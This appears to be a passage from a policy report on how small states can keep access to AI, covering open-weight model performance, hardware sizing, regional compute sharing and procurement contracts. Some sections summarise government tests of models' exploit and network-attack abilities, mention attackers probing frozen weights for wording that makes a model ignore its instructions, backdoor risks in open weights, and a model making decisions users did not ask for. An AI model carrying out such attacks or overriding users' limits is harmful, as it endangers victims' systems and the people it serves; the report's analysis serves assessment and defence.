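K3 scores close to GPT-5.6 Sol throughout but clearly below Fable 5 on documents, law and the exam. Fable 5's scores might have been slightly higher if it had not passed some requests to an older model. All three models scored below 50 on legal research, so an official would have to check the work whichever one the ministry used.

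### Kimi K3 and computer security

Before Moonshot published K3's weights, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, tested the model on security, where a lag does the most harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their two main tests.

The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model in this field, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

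The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, and K3's overall security score is uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison exaggerates what ordinary customers would lose by switching to K3. The public version of Fable passes some security requests to a weaker model, whereas K3's safeguards did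 not stop it from attempting attacks.

Missing safeguards help attackers as well. AISI says the lag between closed and open models gives defenders who can use closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become freely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months for models released by June 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A country that relies only on open models doesn't get that time, because criminals can download the same model on the same day. According to Epoch AI, by October GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An open model can help a ministry find weaknesses in its own systems, but it can't replace early access to frontier models.

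### Fitting a model on a server

To run a model at a useful speed, its weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. The amount of memory depends on how many bits the model uses to store each parameter:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

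The actual download is somewhat larger, at 1,560 gigabytes (Willison, 2026). K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different parameters, so the whole model has to be in memory.

Any government can store K3, which fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, but running it takes far more equipment. The eight Nvidia B200 chips in a typical server have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly too little for K3. It therefore needs sixteen B200s or a server with eight of the newer B300 chips. Even the B300 server can barely hold K3, because its memory must also hold the text of every conversation in progress, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

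Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators because large groups of closely connected chips run the model more efficiently. A small ministry can manage with fewer if its users accept slower answers. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ran K3 on two servers with sixteen B200s in total, handling 32 requests at a time. Each request had about 8,200 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Each user received about nine tokens a second, so an answer took nearly four minutes. At that rate, the two servers would complete about 4,200 answers in an eight-hour day.

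Suppose an island's public service has 2,000 officials who each send ten such requests a day. Handling these 20,000 requests would take five pairs of servers, or 80 chips, which is in the range Moonshot recommends.

A smaller model needs much less hardware. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter model from November 2025, takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and runs on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the series, processes 3,504 tokens a second on each B300 chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300*. If that rate covers tokens read as well as written, eight B300s could handle about three requests a second, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write.

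| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 series |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Weights at four bits | 1,400 GB | 500 GB |
| Smallest setup | 8 B300 or 16 B200 chips | 8 B200 chips |
| Answers in eight hours | 4,200 on 16 B200 chips | almost 90,000 on 8 B300 chips |
| Chips needed for 20,000 requests a day | 80 | 8 |

The comparison in the table favors the smaller model, which ran on newer chips in the best of many configurations and wrote answers half as long. Halving the length of K3's answers would at most double its daily total, but the island would still need 48 chips. Either system would also need spare capacity for busy mornings and broken servers.

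Some offices could run open models on less than a full server. DeepSeek-V3.2, quantized to four bits, runs on two Nvidia GB300 chips, according to vLLM (2026). Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Based on the evidence above, models of both sizes could probably do the following work if they handle the local language well enough.

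| Government task | One-server model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining the right form, as Trinidad and Tobago's Anansi does | yes | yes, but larger than necessary |
| Sorting, summarising and drafting documents | yes, with spot checks | yes, with spot checks |
| Checking a complicated claim against several laws | only as a first draft | yes, if an official reviews it |
| Writing and maintaining software | short jobs | most jobs of up to several hours |
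| Finding unknown security flaws before a skilled attacker does | no | some of them |

An island could therefore buy one server for everyday work and reserve K3 for the few offices that need it. If the benefits office, the main hospital and the security team together sent 4,000 requests a day, a pair of B200 servers would just about handle them.

### Whether good enough is enough

Anton Leicht, whose warnings about access reached Singapore's parliament, thinks states need the best models they can get. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects AI to make competition so tight that firms with slightly weaker models lose business to foreign rivals, as in financial trading, where traders already pay heavily to be microseconds faster. Government offices would struggle to process a flood of AI-written applications and legal challenges, and weak defences would invite attack. Leicht is writing about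 middle powers, but small economies could face the same problems because they also have exporters, courts and computer networks.

UNDP says most countries don't need the most advanced models, and suggests open ones for public-facing services and sensitive records. ORF Middle East considers Chinese open models already good enough for most business work, so buyers choose on price. In AISI's tests, on security tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind the rapid growth in Anthropic's sales.

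Leicht's argument about competition is persuasive for a Maltese software exporter bidding against firms with better tools. It barely applies to a licensing office, which has no rivals and needs only to be accurate and reasonably quick. The argument about AI-written paperwork is also less persuasive, because a model needs less ability to sort a thousand letters than to write a clever one. A well-argued legal challenge may be different, since the government's lawyers would want a model as good as the other side's. Leicht's case is strongest on security, where the K3 assessment supports it.

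Much of this dispute is about which model to use every day. Leicht also recommends keeping a less capable developer within reach, among close allies, in case of a cut-off. A fallback can be worth having even if it is clearly worse than the model it replaces. On the invented island from the section on cut-offs, a year without a model costs $100 million if a quarter of the output that relies on it stops. If an open model meant that only a twentieth of that output stopped, the loss would be $20 million. With a 5% chance of such a cut-off each year, the fallback would save an average of $4 million a year. That is roughly the most the island should pay for it each year, or somewhat more if it particularly fears one very bad year.

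That estimate has two weaknesses. Much of the work at risk is in private firms, which would need their own fallback or a share in the government's. The estimate also assumes that no other hosted model is available. If only one American provider stops selling, most offices can switch to a rival, and the open model adds much less. It is most useful if every American provider cuts off access at once, or for work too sensitive to send abroad.

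### Political limits on open weights

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that relies on them takes on political risk from both China and the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public objections prompted by reports in July 2026 that Washington might restrict Chinese open models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the US government to regulate what models can do and how people use them, but not their publication. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

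OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign the original statement and were reportedly lobbying against its position. Both camps had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and in a survey cited in the Little Tech letter, nearly half of the responding start-ups ran most of their work on open models. According to Mozilla, which had signed the July statement, Washington had considered and rejected a ban by September.

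A future American ban would affect a small state mostly through American companies. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, is American, and so are the largest cloud providers. A Maltese ministry with the weights on its own server would keep its model, but it might lose the American contractor that maintains it, or access to newer models on Hugging Face. ORF Middle East expects Washington to scrutinise countries that use Chinese models widely, as it already does with buyers of Huawei equipment. Malaysia's abandoned plan for Huawei servers suggests that a small government might give in even without a formal ban.

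The Little Tech letter distinguishes between a service that a Chinese company operates or can reach remotely and published weights that run domestically without any such link. It accepts stricter rules for the first in sensitive systems but not for the second. Small governments should make the same distinction. If American officials adopted it too, a ministry running its own copy would have a good answer to any objections they raised.

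A state can also avoid the problem by choosing an American open model, though the best of these are less capable than the best Chinese ones. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that October releases by Meta and the start-up Reflection roughly halved the gap. Without those two releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. By Raschka's December figures, a government that picked Amazon's Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 84 days further behind the frontier.

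China may also limit what it releases. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that cover running restricted models abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3 is already public, so the draft would probably not affect a copy in Fiji. However, officials could still refuse a licence for a future model. Woodward and Rogoyski mention the use of Chinese models in attacks on Chinese interests as a possible trigger.

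Commercial pressure could have the same effect without any government order. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away their best models, because it is hard to earn much from a model anyone can copy. Moonshot's licences have already become stricter. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. K3's licence also requires a separate agreement with Moonshot if a company sells the model as a cloud service and earns more than $20 million a year, a threshold Interconnected calls comically low.

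A ministry that runs K3 for its own staff should not need that agreement, but a national telecoms company that charges to host the model for the whole public service might need it. Governments can avoid the question by choosing a model with a simpler licence, such as DeepSeek V4, which has the permissive MIT licence.

### Flaws inside the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but reading its parameters doesn't reveal how it will behave. The training data usually stays secret. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the detailed information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. ORF Middle East therefore warns that a model can contain bias, deliberate backdoors and security holes whatever its licence, and that open weights only move the opacity from the supplier to the model itself, but it doesn't measure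 how common such flaws are. The tests of Chinese models for political refusals and insecure code, described in the section on value misfit, are better evidence, and a ministry can repeat them on its own copy before using it.

Attackers also have time to study a frozen model's weights in private until they find wording that makes it ignore its instructions. The provider of a hosted model watches for such attacks and updates its filters, but a ministry running its own copy has to do this itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking somewhat better than other Chinese open models, though its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models.

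Two of the limitations Moonshot lists for K3 matter particularly for a fallback. When a request is ambiguous, K3 may make decisions that the user did not ask for, so a benefits office would have to give it explicit limits. K3 can also become very unstable if it continues a conversation that another model began. In a cut-off, staff would have to restart their unfinished work, and a programmer who had only redirected the office's software to K3 might not notice the problem until the answers went wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular practice switches for critical systems, which would expose such faults while the main model is still running.

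## Domestic and regional compute

A ministry that has stored an open-weight model still needs a machine to run it on. It can buy one, share one with neighbouring countries, or rent one from a foreign company with a data centre nearby. The ministry's protection depends on who controls the machine.

### Three tests of control

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much of a country's AI compute is on its territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the companies that supply the chips are. Local courts and inspectors have power over data centres on the country's territory. The owner's nationality determines which foreign government can give the operator orders. The chipmaker's nationality matters mostly for expansion and replacement, because chips already in place keep working.

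| Machine | On the user's territory? | Owner | Main chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft server in Ireland, used from Malta | no | American company | Nvidia |
| Amazon data centre in Singapore, used from Singapore | yes | American company | Nvidia |
| Ministry's own server in Valletta | yes | Maltese state | Nvidia |
| Shared Caribbean facility in Trinidad, used from Jamaica | no | Jamaica and its partners | Nvidia |

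No smaller economy passes the chip test. Passing the other two is realistic for a server room but much harder for a national cloud.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres in one area) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered Nvidia's AI chips. Singapore had five of the 101, more than any country except China (27) and the United States (22). Malta and the Caribbean and Pacific island states had no cloud regions.

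The same researchers later added three European providers and counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was the only African country with AI chips in these clouds, and Brazil the only one in South America. The 2023 count also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the newer count probably left out older chips. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI data centres on their territory run by their own companies.

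S&P Global (2026) reports that six large cloud providers opened 15 regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, though not all regions have AI chips. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the census method shows which chips a location offers but not how many. The method also leaves out government machines and small local cloud companies, so a country missing from the map could still own enough chips for a fallback. One server can handle a small administration's everyday work.

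### How foreign law reaches a local data centre

Malta has authority over an American-run data centre in Valletta because the building is on its territory (the territorial principle), and the United States has authority because an American company runs it (the nationality principle). If Malta forbade the company to obey an American order, the company would have to break one country's law, and it has far more to lose in the United States.

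*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates who operates data centres outside the United States, using 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Among projects meant for AI, they operated 27%, or 56% by value. Domestic companies ran projects worth only 11% of the total.

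The true American share could be higher, because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about three-quarters of the value. Richardson and colleagues caution that control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation as well as on a legal claim.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that are supposed to solve this problem. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), sorts these services into three types.

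- **Provider-run clouds with extra controls.** Customers can, for example, hold their own encryption keys, so that Microsoft can't read their stored files. The keys don't stop Microsoft from switching off the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one.
- **Partner-run clouds.** A local company operates the provider's technology. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's. This blocks many foreign demands for data, but the operator still needs Google's software.
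- **Disconnected clouds.** Local staff run these on site, cut off from the provider's global network and sometimes from the internet. They offer the best protection against a shutdown, and their buyers are mostly defence and security agencies.

Partner-run clouds need a capable local company, which a small state may not have. Nvidia's "AI factories", prebuilt data centres for AI, often rely on the national telecoms operator, but in some small states that operator is foreign-owned. Tunisie Telecom controls Malta's GO, and Liberty Latin America owns Jamaica's Flow. Using such an operator could make the service subject to a third country's law as well as America's.

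### What national programmes have bought

In April 2026, CNAS found that about 70% of government-backed AI projects disclosed a foreign partner. By the August update, the total had grown to 184 projects and the share had fallen to 63%. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involved an American company. The decline suggests somewhat more local control, but a project without a disclosed partner may still run on foreign chips.

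Small states have only just started backing projects. In the first half of 2026, CNAS recorded its first Caribbean project, in the Dominican Republic, and its first Pacific project. Forty per cent of the countries in its index back a single project, and some projects are not running. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

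Larger countries have bought substantial computing capacity but still depend on foreign suppliers. According to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, India's public AI programme had 38,000 AI chips by early 2026, all from American firms. The United Arab Emirates is also paying for a supercomputer, built with the American chipmaker Cerebras, that will be in India and follow Indian data rules. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence", meaning a country accepts some foreign suppliers while keeping control over how it uses the technology.

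The United Arab Emirates has far fewer people but has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. It first used both American and Chinese technology, but after Washington restricted exports to it in 2023, it moved closer to the United States and adopted American security standards. Joshi thinks its investments in American firms and its hosting of American supercomputers have given it bargaining power. Trinidad and Tobago can make similar concessions but cannot afford similar investments.

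G42, the Emirati company behind the Indian supercomputer, also plans to build, own and run AI facilities for other governments. A small state that signed up would get a data centre on its territory with an Emirati owner and, most likely, American chips. The state would gain a supplier from outside the two producer states, but that supplier depends on American export licences.

OpenAI's models became better at Icelandic without Iceland having to build anything. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the arrangement as a trade of good local data for access. It was cheap, but it gave Iceland no control over the models or the machines they run on. Building domestic compute has its own risks. American export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI has recently backed away from data centre projects in Britain and Norway. Britain and Norway are much richer than most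 small states, but they still got less than they expected when a foreign partner changed its plans.

According to a 2025 analysis on The Republic of Agora, which cites Europe's Gaia-X cloud project, government-backed infrastructure often becomes a stranded investment. Gaia-X is a warning about political ambition, but it was mainly an attempt to agree common rules for many cloud companies, so it provides little evidence about whether a ministry can keep a two-server system running.

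### Why size matters

Chips are easy to buy in small numbers, but the staff and backup equipment needed to run them don't shrink in proportion. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A data centre needs those five people, a backup generator and a second network connection whether it has one server or fifty.

Small users also leave most of their capacity idle. The hypothetical public service from the previous section sends 20,000 requests a day. One server running a one-trillion-parameter model could answer almost 90,000 in a working day, so the service would use about 22% of the server's capacity during working hours and 5% over a whole week. Fifteen countries with the same demand would need 30 servers if each bought its own and a spare, but only five, including one spare, if they shared. At an assumed $500,000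 a server, sharing would reduce the total cost from $15 million to $2.5 million.

A larger facility that could serve banks and hospitals as well as ministries might cost $50 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The table shows what $50 million would mean for the fifteen members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), assuming their combined GDP is about $130 billion.

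| Who pays | Cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A $5 billion economy, alone | $50 million | 1% |
| The same economy, one of fifteen equal shares | $3.3 million | 0.07% |
| Dominica (GDP about $0.7 billion), equal share | $3.3 million | 0.5% |
| Dominica, share based on GDP | $0.3 million | 0.04% |

Under the earlier assumptions, a fallback is worth about $4 million a year to an island with a GDP of $10 billion. A $50 million facility that lasts five years costs $10 million a year before power and staff, which is more than the fallback is worth to the island. If fifteen economies split that cost equally, the island would pay about $0.7 million a year, well below the fallback's value.

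Dominica would gain about $0.3 million a year if benefits were proportional to the size of each economy. An equal share of the cost would be more than twice that, while a share based on GDP would be about $50,000. Whether the smallest members should join therefore depends on how members split the cost. Trinidad and Tobago would pay about a fifth of the total under the GDP rule and would probably want the building and its jobs in return.

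Buying too much compute is also a risk. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a server left idle for three years could be replaced by one more than three times as powerful for the same money. A region could start small and add servers as its ministries find uses for them.

### Whether sharing works

Europe has the most experience with regional compute. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers with EU and national money. The EU's part of the computing time, up to half on the largest machines, is open to researchers and companies across the Union. Countries that helped pay for a machine share the rest. Iceland, for instance, helped pay for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland.

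Applicants submit proposals, reviewers compare them, and the winners get a fixed amount of computing time, usually for a year or less. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won two million chip-hours in a 2024 competition and used them on the LUMI supercomputer to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. At $1 per chip-hour, a low price for an AI chip, the award was worth $2 million. Latvia, which has fewer than two million people, could hardly have bought such a machine itself.

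Tilde's success doesn't show that small members get a fair share overall, and competitions probably favour countries with experienced research groups. In 2025 EuroHPC chose Malta and Cyprus, among others, to host "AI Factory Antennas", centres that help local users work on a supercomputer elsewhere. Malta's antenna may matter more to it than the formal right to apply.

EuroHPC's supercomputers are far better suited to training a Maltese language model than to serving as a fallback for Malta's benefits office. Jobs wait in a queue and grants of computing time expire, while a benefits office needs answers within seconds on any working day. A small state that wants a shared fallback needs a permanent right to use machines reserved for running models.

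African plans are at an earlier stage. The University of Cape Town is building shared AI compute for universities, with a reported infrastructure grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million). According to CNAS's index, the university expects about 100 users in the first year and 300 from at least five institutions by the third. If it reaches 300, the grant works out at $14,000 per user. How much a university in, say, Lesotho gains will depend on the rules for allocating and charging for computing time, which aren't public yet.

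The Caribbean Telecommunications Union wants the region to have enough shared infrastructure to reduce its dependence, but considers frontier-scale compute neither feasible nor necessary. Its July 2026 report deliberately omits a costed plan and suggests that hardware isn't the main obstacle. In a 2023 assessment, sixteen Caribbean countries averaged 51 out of 100 for data and infrastructure, but 33 for government readiness and 28 for their technology sectors.

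The Caribbean Court of Justice, another shared regional institution, draws its budget from a $100 million trust fund that governments set up in advance, so one member's missed payment can't leave it without money. A compute facility could fund its wages and power bills the same way. However, Trinidad and Tobago hosts the court but still sends its final appeals to London. Governments may similarly pay for a shared computer and continue to buy ChatGPT.

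### Power, cables and emergencies

Singh and Sengupta divide AI sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) notes that compute has the heaviest physical footprint of the four. But a domestic fallback for foreign AI services would have a small footprint. An eight-chip server and its cooling draw about 20 kilowatts. At 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price on an island that burns diesel for electricity, a year's power costs about $61,000.

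Training takes much more power. Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer, draws roughly 5 megawatts, which would cost about $15 million a year at that price. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, about as much as all of Barbados uses at its peak.

Tropical heat and scarce fresh water make cooling harder, but newer systems help. One French government system removes 97% of its heat with warm water piped directly to the chips, so it needs less chilling than an air-cooled room. Power cuts are a greater worry. A Pacific server room that runs on diesel faces the same fuel shocks as the rest of the island, though it uses so little fuel that a government could store enough for months.

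Domestic servers are less exposed to international cable failures than shared regional ones. After the 2022 eruption broke Tonga's cable, a server in Tonga could have kept serving local offices, while a shared server in Fiji would have been unreachable by cable. Caribbean countries may also depend on the United States to reach each other. An older study for the ITU found that 75 to 85% of Latin American and Caribbean internet traffic passed through Miami. If that is still true, a request from Jamaica to a computer in Trinidad could travel through Florida. A shared regional computer would therefore need direct connections between the countries using it.

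The hardest question about a shared computing facility is who gets to use it in a crisis. Caribbean governments have pooled hurricane insurance since 2007, which works because a storm usually hits only a few members. An American access cut-off would affect every member at once, so the facility has to be large enough to run all their essential work at the same time. The savings come from sharing staff, buildings and spare servers.

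Members sharing a regional facility should agree on the order of access before they need it. Each could have a guaranteed minimum for its hospitals, benefits office and security team, with only the remaining capacity going to universities and firms. A second site in another member country would protect the others if a hurricane hit the host or its government tried to put its own needs first. Without these protections, a small member would depend on the government of Trinidad and Tobago instead of the US government.

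Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* makes the strongest case for a modest shared reserve. It argues that governments can't enforce rules on AI suppliers when it matters most if they have no alternative. On this view, a few servers are worth having even if they don't match the frontier, provided they make it possible to leave a supplier. Consistent with the arithmetic above, a small state might sensibly keep one server at home for work that can't stop, even when the cable is broken, and share a larger facility for everything else.

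### A joint frontier model

Some people think middle powers should stop hedging and build a frontier model together. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht estimated that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips to do this. The likely participants are European countries, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

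Four or five of the EU's planned "gigafactories", with about 100,000 processors each, would supply at most a sixth of the three million chips needed. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, three million chips would also require four to five gigawatts of power.

Leicht says the group could afford the project but probably won't attempt it. No treasury wants to borrow for a model with no clear customers. Washington could also stop the project, which would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents (the AI tools that now do much of the work of building new models). The United States could also apply pressure through tariffs or intelligence sharing. The June restrictions on Fable make American consent even less likely, since a government that wanted to keep such a model from foreigners has little reason to help them build their own.

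The argument for building a domestic frontier model is that a country can't otherwise be sure of having one, because open models might fall behind and the US government might become unreliable. Leicht also thinks a lead of a few months could compound if companies use better models to develop better products, which then produce the data for the next round of development.

Malta might join through the EU. If members paid in proportion to GDP, the joint model's $500 billion cost over four years would come to about 0.37% of each member's GDP a year. Malta's share would be around $100 million a year, close to its whole digitalisation budget. On the earlier assumptions, a 5% yearly chance of losing access for a year costs an economy an average of 0.05% of GDP a year, or about $14 million for Malta. As insurance against a cut-off, the joint model would therefore cost about seven times what it saves.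 It would make sense only if it also earned money or if Leicht is right about compounding.

Trinidad and Tobago could gain more by staying out. It would pay nothing towards the model and might later buy access to it, just as anyone can now use Europe's Galileo satellites. The model would come from a third group of governments, so an American order would be less likely to cut off every good supplier at once.

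But a satellite signal can serve more people at no extra cost, whereas every answer from a model takes computing power. If chips were scarce, the members would probably serve their own citizens first, and the US government might attach conditions to the chips that limited foreign sales. A country that hadn't paid would then need an agreement that guaranteed it access.

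## Contracts, several suppliers and access agreements

The government of a smaller economy can seek a promise of access from a provider through a contract, or from a producer state through an agreement between governments. Either costs far less than a data centre. Contracts protect fairly well against a company's own decisions, such as raising a price or retiring a model, but do little if the company's government orders it to stop providing access.

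### Clauses a public buyer can ask for

A ministry that negotiates nothing gets the provider's standard terms. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a change to the public price list takes effect fourteen days after OpenAI posts it. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer may leave, but must give notice within five business days. After the contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within thirty days. To change any of this, a ministry has to get its conditions into the order form, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. Under the agreement, conditions in the ministry's own purchase order are "null and void".

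The order form can cap the price, which works better than fixing it because the cost of a given standard of work is falling. Suppose the hypothetical office in the section on prices had fixed its August 2025 bill of $325 a month for three years. If the same work cost a fifth as much a year later, the office would be overpaying by $260 a month. The two sides also need to agree how much work the price buys, or a provider short of chips can tighten its usage limits instead of raising the price. A free first year, such as Malta's, needs a written renewal price.

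Notice and transition periods give a buyer time to change suppliers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination* that Anthropic can end a commercial contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The hypothetical tax office from an earlier section needed two months to move to another model, so it would want at least that much notice, with the old service running until the new one works.

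An office that has tested one model thoroughly can ask the provider to keep that exact version available until an agreed date, and to run it alongside its successor for a few months. Keeping one version for years can mean missing security improvements, which usually come with newer versions. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies, instead require the supplier to repeat its checks after a "Substantial Modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The buyer may then order an audit.

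The Commission's template is strongest on testing. If the buyer asks, the supplier must test the system "in the environment of the Public Organisation", using measures and thresholds set beforehand. It must also document how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. A Caribbean ministry could use these two provisions to demand separate error rates for claims in English and in Creole. This is probably the best contractual protection against value misfit.

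The supplier must hand over the system's logs at the end of the contract and provide the buyer's data "in a common file format" on request. An office that uses a hosted model should also keep its own copies of its instructions, test questions and tuning examples so that it doesn't have to rebuild them for the next supplier.

A small ministry may find the full template difficult to use. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a lighter version for lower-risk systems and a commentary. The template has no price cap and no notice period for withdrawal, so the buyer has to negotiate those in the main contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticised an earlier version of the clauses and warned that governments under pressure to buy AI could end up with "botched AI acquisitions".

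Since September 2025 the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including those in Malta, a right to switch providers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running and help with the transfer. If a move within 30 days is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months. The provider must also "support the customer's exit strategy", and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching.

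The switching rights in the EU Data Act have gaps. Customers never have to give more than two months' notice, but the switching rules set no minimum notice for a provider that ends the contract. *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the Act covers only some software services and doesn't ban early termination fees. Providers don't have to hand over anything protected as intellectual property or trade secrets, which probably includes a hosted model that the customer paid to tune. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on switching charges.

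The EU Data Act's rules may also change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists planned exemptions for small businesses, and Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the negotiations as unfinished. The Act doesn't cover ministries in Singapore or Trinidad and Tobago, but they could copy its wording into their contracts.

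The most ambitious request is escrow, in which the supplier deposits a copy of the model's weights with a neutral third party, who releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the model. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code. A leading provider is very unlikely to agree, because the weights are its most valuable asset. Sending them abroad could also require an export licence.

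Escrow is more realistic for the Valletta company that sells a Maltese-language assistant. If the company had tuned an open-weight model, an insurer that relied on the assistant could ask the company to deposit the tuned weights, code and instructions. The insurer would still need a machine to run the model.

| Clause | Exposure it reduces | If the producer state orders the service to stop |
|---|---|---|
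| Price cap | price increases | no help |
| Notice and transition period | withdrawal by the company | the order overrides it |
| Fixed model version | early retirement of a tested model | the order overrides it |
| Testing in the buyer's own setting | value misfit | the buyer can reuse its tests on a replacement |
| Export of data and settings | slow and costly moves | helps if the buyer already has up-to-date copies |
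| Exit help | slow and costly moves | helps if the order doesn't bind the supplier |
| Weights in escrow | bankruptcy, end of support | helps only if the copy is already in the country and the buyer may use it |

### Orders that override a contract

Providers' contracts protect them against their own governments' decisions. OpenAI may suspend a customer, without notice if necessary, when it is "required to do so by law", and it is not liable for failures caused by "governmental action". According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may suspend a service that is "prohibited by applicable law" or that has become materially more expensive to provide. The cost provision should worry the smallest states, because if new rules made foreign customers expensive to check, a provider could drop them without breaking its contract, much as large banks dropped Belize.

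Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers had no contractual remedy when Anthropic disabled its newest models in June 2026. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) proposes that contracts with governments forbid providers to withdraw service unilaterally during a conflict. Gupta is writing about military systems in larger countries, but a hospital or tax office could ask for a similar clause. It would restrain a company that chose to withdraw service, but no company can promise that its government won't intervene.

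Compensation would be small even if the provider were at fault. OpenAI limits its liability in most cases to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and usually excludes lost profits. The hypothetical tax office pays $200,000 a year and would lose about $1 million in a two-month break, so it could recover at most a fifth of its loss. The dispute would go to arbitration, under Irish law for a Maltese customer and Californian law for one in Singapore or Trinidad and Tobago. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the newer terms keep the liability cap.

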